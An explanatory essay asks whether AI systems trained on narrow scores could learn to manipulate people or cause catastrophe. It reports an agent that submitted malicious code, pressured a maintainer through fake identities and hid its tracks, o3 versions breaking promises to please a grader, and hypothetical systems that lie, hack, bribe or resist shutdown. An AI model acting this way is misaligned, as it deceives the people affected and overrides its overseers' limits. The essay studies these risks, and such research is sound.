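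The models differ less clearly in persuasiveness than rankings suggest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four of them in an experiment with 6,157 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect, 0.187 on the study's scale, and Grok 4 had the smallest, 0.118. This difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Comparisons with people also increasingly favor the models, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates.

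To distinguish manipulation from other influence, researchers have to examine how a model influences people as well as how much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and decisions change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. A model could use manipulative tactics often with little effect, or have a large effect just by arguing well.

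### A general agent with a narrow task

A system can also manipulate people when nobody has scored it on their responses. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which several AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute's *Incident Report* describes the worst run, in which Claude Mythos 5, a general model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real public software project. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

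Here the agent tried to influence a person because that person was in the way of its goal. It acted covertly and changed its approach when people became suspicious, so planning is a more reasonable explanation here than it is for a headline that happened to attract clicks. Step 4 therefore doesn't strictly depend on step 3. An agent with general ability and internet access can find manipulation useful even in a task whose goal doesn't mention people.

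Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. The test was unusual because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going outside its limits, though the model overstepped in some correctly configured runs too.

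It is also unclear whether the agent treated the maintainer as a real person. In replays of the test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi et al., 2026) found that the agent often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) treats the incident as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably respect the limits it had been given.

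Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from the same moment with Mythos 5 and three other models. Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for the others. General ability therefore doesn't automatically produce this kind of behavior. It is a separate question whether a system trained to raise a score would keep pursuing it in new situations.

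### Narrow products, general models and simulated people

Only the feed studies concern narrow products. They involve real users and show that ranking changes what people see and how long they stay, but they found little sign of lasting political change over three months.

The experiments with ratings, sales, elections and juries all started with general models and trained them on a narrow score, much as Meta did with AdLlama. Their evidence of deception and targeting comes from simulated people. El and Zou tested how well one trained model appealed to human buyers, but not whether it deceived them. The GPT-4o update involved a general model and real users, whose ratings were one score among several. The persuasion experiments also used general models and real people, and measured all influence, honest or not. Mythos 5 was a general agent that tried to deceive a real person, but it wasn't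 scored on anyone's reaction in that task.

None of this work tracks a narrow product over months as it learns from real people and measures whether it starts to manipulate them. The companies that run feeds and ad systems are best placed to do this because they have the users, the training records and the ability to compare versions.

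## What a catastrophe would need beyond manipulation

If a chatbot encourages a user's drug habit because such replies earned good ratings, it does harm, but its developers can retrain it or switch it off. A system could endanger humanity, as in step 5, only if it kept pursuing its score in situations nobody planned for and could overcome the people who tried to stop it. Training on a score doesn't automatically produce such a system.

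### From a score to a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume that a system trained on reward will pursue reward. When an action earns a high reward, the training algorithm just strengthens the computation that led to it.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The training strengthens something like "if there is trash ahead, pick it up". Suppose the robot later finds out about the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to care about that. Drexler made a similar point in 2019, that rewards steer a system's learning and are not what the trained system values.

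By the same reasoning, an ad generator trained on clicks might end up with habits such as mentioning discounts and keeping sentences short. If it got access to a bot farm that could supply a million fake clicks, a generator with only these habits would go on writing short sentences about discounts, while one that pursued clicks would use the bots. Turner claimed only that people shouldn't expect the second kind by default, not that it's impossible.

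Manipulation can also be a habit, so a product trained on clicks could still harm its readers even if Turner's argument is right. The argument matters more for step 5, because a habit that worked on last year's readers won't lead a system to invent a new plan when engineers get in its way.

A system can also end up with a goal that is neither the reward nor what its developers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal in a new situation, even though the developers rewarded the right behavior throughout training. This happens because several goals can fit the same training data. The paper defines the problem by behavior alone, so the system doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

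In one experiment, an agent in a simple computer game earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. The researchers trained the agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the monsters were often all gone after the early part, but the agent kept collecting shields and missed apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced play without monsters, and they switched to apples as intended.

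Shah and colleagues also imagine a scheduling assistant that has learned to book restaurant tables for a user, Alice, who always met her friends over dinner. When a pandemic starts, she asks for a video call instead. The assistant praises the curry she has been missing, then falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. It was never rewarded for changing her mind, but it manipulates her because it learned the goal "book restaurants" rather than "book what Alice prefers". Before the pandemic, both goals led to the same bookings.

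Their most dramatic story concerns a system that writes changes to software. Human programmers compare its proposed changes, and the company trains it on those judgments. Someone clicks a "merge" button to add good changes to the software. The system also has internet access and gradually learns about much more than programming, including that it is an AI whose developers would shut it down if it misbehaved. Its actual goal turns out to be getting people to click "merge". For a long time, the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once it can act without its overseers noticing, it hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click.

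Shah and colleagues call this story quite implausible as told, but say they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They also acknowledge that they designed many of their experiments to produce misgeneralization, so the experiments don't show how common it is. The system in the story starts as a large language and code model and becomes dangerous because of what it learns from the internet. A company could have withheld internet access.

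### Evidence that models learn to follow the grader

A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a well-intentioned one because both behave identically whenever developers reward the behavior they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. If the first copy is then more willing than the second to finish the task at any cost, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing its actions.

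The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
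|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar trend with coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader over users or developers, but their responses to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the model could see a note implying that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one.

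This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes earns reward. It doesn't contradict Turner's account of how rewards work, but it suggests that reward-seeking can become common by the end of a long training run. The results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't establish how the released model behaves. In the early version, both sets of invented documents also had the side effect of making the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

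Reward-seeking in this sense is also narrower than a general drive to get reward. Højmark and colleagues treat it as something a model can do in some kinds of situations but not others. Anthropic found a clear case when it deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated inventively on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would help with the plot if the researchers told it that they were grading it and made a grader clearly visible.

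*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a similar experiment with two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Both learned to cheat on coding tasks, and some of the cheating carried over to new tasks, but they missed obvious shortcuts and generally didn't try very hard. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the score-driven misbehavior of current AIs as "somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles the pursuit of good performance in training and tests. Systems that cheat when they notice a grader are still far from planning for years to keep their scores high.

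### Why training on one task may matter

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, for one round of selection:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose 40% of an ad generator's texts are specific and the rest are vague, and specific texts earn twice the reward. Invented details don't affect the reward, but they appear in 30% of the specific texts and only 10% of the vague ones, so at first 18% of all texts contain them. If each text's share of the next round is proportional to its reward, that figure rises to about 21%, because inventions are more common in specific texts.

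Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like these more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because every training environment has a reward. *Physics of RL* suggests a similar hypothesis, based on a simple mathematical model in which enough variety made reward-seeking dominate even when it started out very rare.

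To see how this could work, suppose a model can do well at a task either through a habit that works only on that task or by reasoning about what the grader wants, which works on every task. In this invented example, the habit starts out 10,000 times as common as the reasoning. Each round of training on a task makes both strategies twice as common relative to useless behavior, and the company can afford 20 rounds.

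With one task, both strategies double 20 times, so the habit stays 10,000 times as common. With two tasks, each habit doubles only 10 times while reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times, so each habit ends up about 10 times as common as the reasoning. With four tasks, each habit doubles 5 times, and reasoning about the grader ends up about three times as common. The example assumes that this reasoning carries over perfectly from one task to another, which doesn't happen in real models.

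If the prediction is right, a product trained from scratch on a single task should be less likely to become a reward-seeker than a general model trained on thousands of tasks. This is an inference from the framework, not an experimental result. It suggests a click-trained ad generator would mostly acquire habits that get clicks, some of them possibly manipulative, and that its training would do little to make it pursue high scores in general.

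The inference applies much less to products built on a general model. If an ad company fine-tunes such a model on only one task, the model may still keep reward-seeking it learned in earlier training. The inference is also weaker for voice assistants, because a single product is trained on tasks as varied as booking tables, answering questions and controlling lights.

### Why many goals might favor power

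Even a system that firmly pursues a goal may not threaten anyone. The argument that such a system would be dangerous goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a chess-playing robot. A robot whose goal is to win at chess can't win while it is switched off. It could play better with more computers, and it would win fewer games if somebody gave it a different goal. Omohundro concluded that unless its makers took special care, a sufficiently advanced robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The same reasoning applies to other goals that sound harmless, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more power.

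Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simplified case, an AI can reach one lasting outcome by accepting shutdown and three others by staying on. If its goal is random, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, so staying on is best for three goals out of four. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, staying on would be best for 99 goals out of 100.

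The theorems cover a broader class of environments with certain symmetries. "Power" here means roughly how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. For most goals in these environments, the best strategy tends to keep more options open.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general bias toward the other behaviors usually predicted, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concluded that the biases he did find at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

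David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that AI agents are likely to seek power and disempower humanity in the process. An agent can keep its options open without threatening anyone. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids falling down the stairs has more rooms left to clean.

The theorems also describe agents that have found the best strategy for their goal, while training produces systems with habits, blind spots and partly learned goals. Redwood Research says an AI can have motivations, such as closing every open bracket in code, without having a coherent long-term goal. Real goals also aren't random, because developers choose what to reward. A system whose goal is fully satisfied by labeling the next email has no use for more computers.

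The critics have shown that power-seeking doesn't follow from having a goal, but not that it is unlikely in a capable agent with an open-ended, long-term goal, the case that worries Omohundro most. A strong reward-seeker might be such an agent, because controlling the process that calculates its score would be the surest way to keep the score high.

### The AI that removes spam

In Musk's scenario, a machine built to remove spam concludes that the best way to do so is to get rid of people. Whether that conclusion makes sense, even for a superintelligent machine, depends on how its makers score its performance.

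If a spam filter earns a point for every message it sorts correctly, eliminating humans would stop it from earning points, since there would be no more mail to sort. It would score higher by encouraging people to send more easily recognized spam.

If a spam filter loses a point for every spam message it delivers, it could get a perfect score by blocking all mail. A world without people would also give it a perfect score, but would be much harder to bring about. Its makers could prevent it from blocking everything by also deducting a point for every good message it blocks. The filter could then avoid all errors by shutting down the mail server. People become an obstacle only at this point, because they would restart the server. The filter gains from acting against them only if its score counts errors far into the future and people can undo the easy solutions.

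To carry out such a plan, an ordinary spam filter would also need a model of the world in which people send spam, mail servers run on machines that people maintain, and the filter itself is a program that people can change. Counting words provides none of this. A large language model already has much of it, because people have written about these things.

The filter would also have to act outside the mailbox, because it can't buy equipment or break into a computer just by classifying messages. A company would have to give it tools such as a web browser, a bank account or the ability to run code, as companies already do with general agents.

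A catastrophe would also require long-term planning. A scheme to remove humanity would take many steps that don't improve the system's score until the end, and training on individual spam verdicts doesn't reward those steps. The system would have to learn long-term planning from other training and then apply it to spam filtering.

Finally, the machine would have to resist correction. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model did nothing to prevent it. A machine trying to survive a rollback would have to hide its plans, copy itself elsewhere or persuade the engineers to leave it alone. Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, but that is a small part of resisting correction and far easier than defeating everyone who would respond to an open attack.

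These four requirements aren't independent, so the chance of all four occurring together can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities. If each had a 10% chance, multiplying would give 1 in 10,000. But a general agent may arrive with a detailed model of the world, tools and some ability to plan, leaving resistance to correction as the main uncertainty. The machine in Musk's example is therefore much easier to imagine as a general agent assigned to deal with spam than as a spam filter that grew into one. In that case, most of the danger comes from the agent's general abilities, and a different assignment could be just as dangerous.

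### Harm without a single scheming system

Catastrophe might not require any system to plot against people. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a gradual failure in which AI gets very good at improving whatever people can easily measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. In this scenario, as more of the economy and government runs on systems optimized for such measures, human deliberation has less and less influence on where society is going. Christiano also describes a more sudden failure involving systems that seek influence for themselves.

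Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that the gradual version needed much stronger evidence. New technologies usually do more good than harm, and people tend to restrict uses that are clearly disastrous. Google's search engine, for example, optimizes measurable quantities but has still made information much easier to find.

Ngo also doubted that narrow systems could do what the story requires. Suppose a police AI lowers reported crime by hiding crimes. To keep doing so, it would have to stop surveys and researchers from revealing the truth and overcome the people who objected. That takes general reasoning and long-term planning, so the system would be a misaligned AGI rather than a narrow program with a crude score. A system that general should also be easier to train on vaguer goals, such as following the spirit of an instruction.

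On competition, Ngo argued that large technology companies have plenty of money to spare, governments can punish them, and much of the economy depends on innovation, which is hard to measure. He made a partial exception for products such as addictive news feeds, where companies might race to the bottom.

Christiano answered that he had never meant to limit the story to narrow or non-agentic systems. Until now, only human reasoning has steered the future, but he worried that automated reasoning could soon compete with it for influence and might work better for some goals than for others. In his view, people could benefit enormously from AI and still lose control of the long-term outcome.

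Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether a news feed steers the future at all. Ngo thought that Facebook's feed steers it weakly, toward political polarization, without being an agent, and he asked whether many such feeds would be a serious long-term concern. Christiano replied that the feed steers the world toward polarization in roughly the sense that a toaster steers it toward toast. The feed would be steering if it chose posts for their long-term effect on polarization. But if polarization is only a side effect of choosing posts that get clicks, a feed that is better at getting clicks need not produce more of it.

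He thought A/B testing was much closer to steering. A company that compares versions across more users and over longer periods will get better at moving the world toward whatever it measures. The company's whole process of testing and selection can steer more than any single version of the feed does, which fits the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

The rest of the dispute was about how goals carry over from short tasks to long ones. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the laborious evaluations they can do after release. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying a deployed system, and a system that had never trained on their findings would have little practice at fooling them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two, because developers would also look for training methods that did well in the laborious evaluations.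 He worried that a system trained to follow instructions would instead learn to do whatever its evaluators would rate highly.

Ngo thought that was possible but that systems would more naturally learn to follow instructions, since early in training they might have no concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues' results support Christiano on this point, at least for models without safety training. Today's language models are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before anyone starts rewarding them, and the later versions of o3 increasingly did what they believed the grader would reward. But the results come from individual coding tasks, so they can't settle whether society would fail to notice a slow loss of control. By the end of the exchange, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument than when he had read it as a claim about narrow systems, and Christiano agreed that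 parts of his own story were probably unrealistic.

Addiction is the clearest way a narrow product might do great harm without any plan. The AI "drug" that Turchin and Denkenberger warn of wouldn't need to understand the world, only to find what keeps people using it. Ngo expected AI-driven addiction to become a public health problem but not a catastrophe. He argued that most people don't become addicted even to heroin, because they know the danger and avoid it, and he expected people to adopt protective tools such as website blockers. His comparison is less reassuring about a voice assistant that people also need for work than about products they recognize as addictive.

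Many separate failures could also combine. Shah and colleagues point out that training always relies on some background conditions, such as cheap clean water or the absence of a world war. If one of these changed, a few AI systems might start pursuing the wrong goals. The disruption they caused could change conditions for other systems, which might then fail as well.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine a catastrophe that no human or AI intends. Robots take over nearly all useful work, gain legal rights and become the economy's main customers. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than farmland, and most people eventually starve. This could happen even if no score rewarded manipulation.

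Their story about a social media AI that steals an AGI depends on a different mistake. In it, society strictly limits systems it classifies as AGI but lets narrow ones act in public without approval, because most people believe narrow systems have no drives of their own. If some did, by imitating people, pick up a desire to survive, classifying products by the range of tasks they perform would miss the dangerous ones.

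Both stories are hypothetical. Imitation could more plausibly produce a desire to survive in general models than in most narrow ones, because general models learn from novels and online forums, which are full of people trying to stay alive. A narrow model might learn only from a record of which videos people watched to the end, which contains very little of that.
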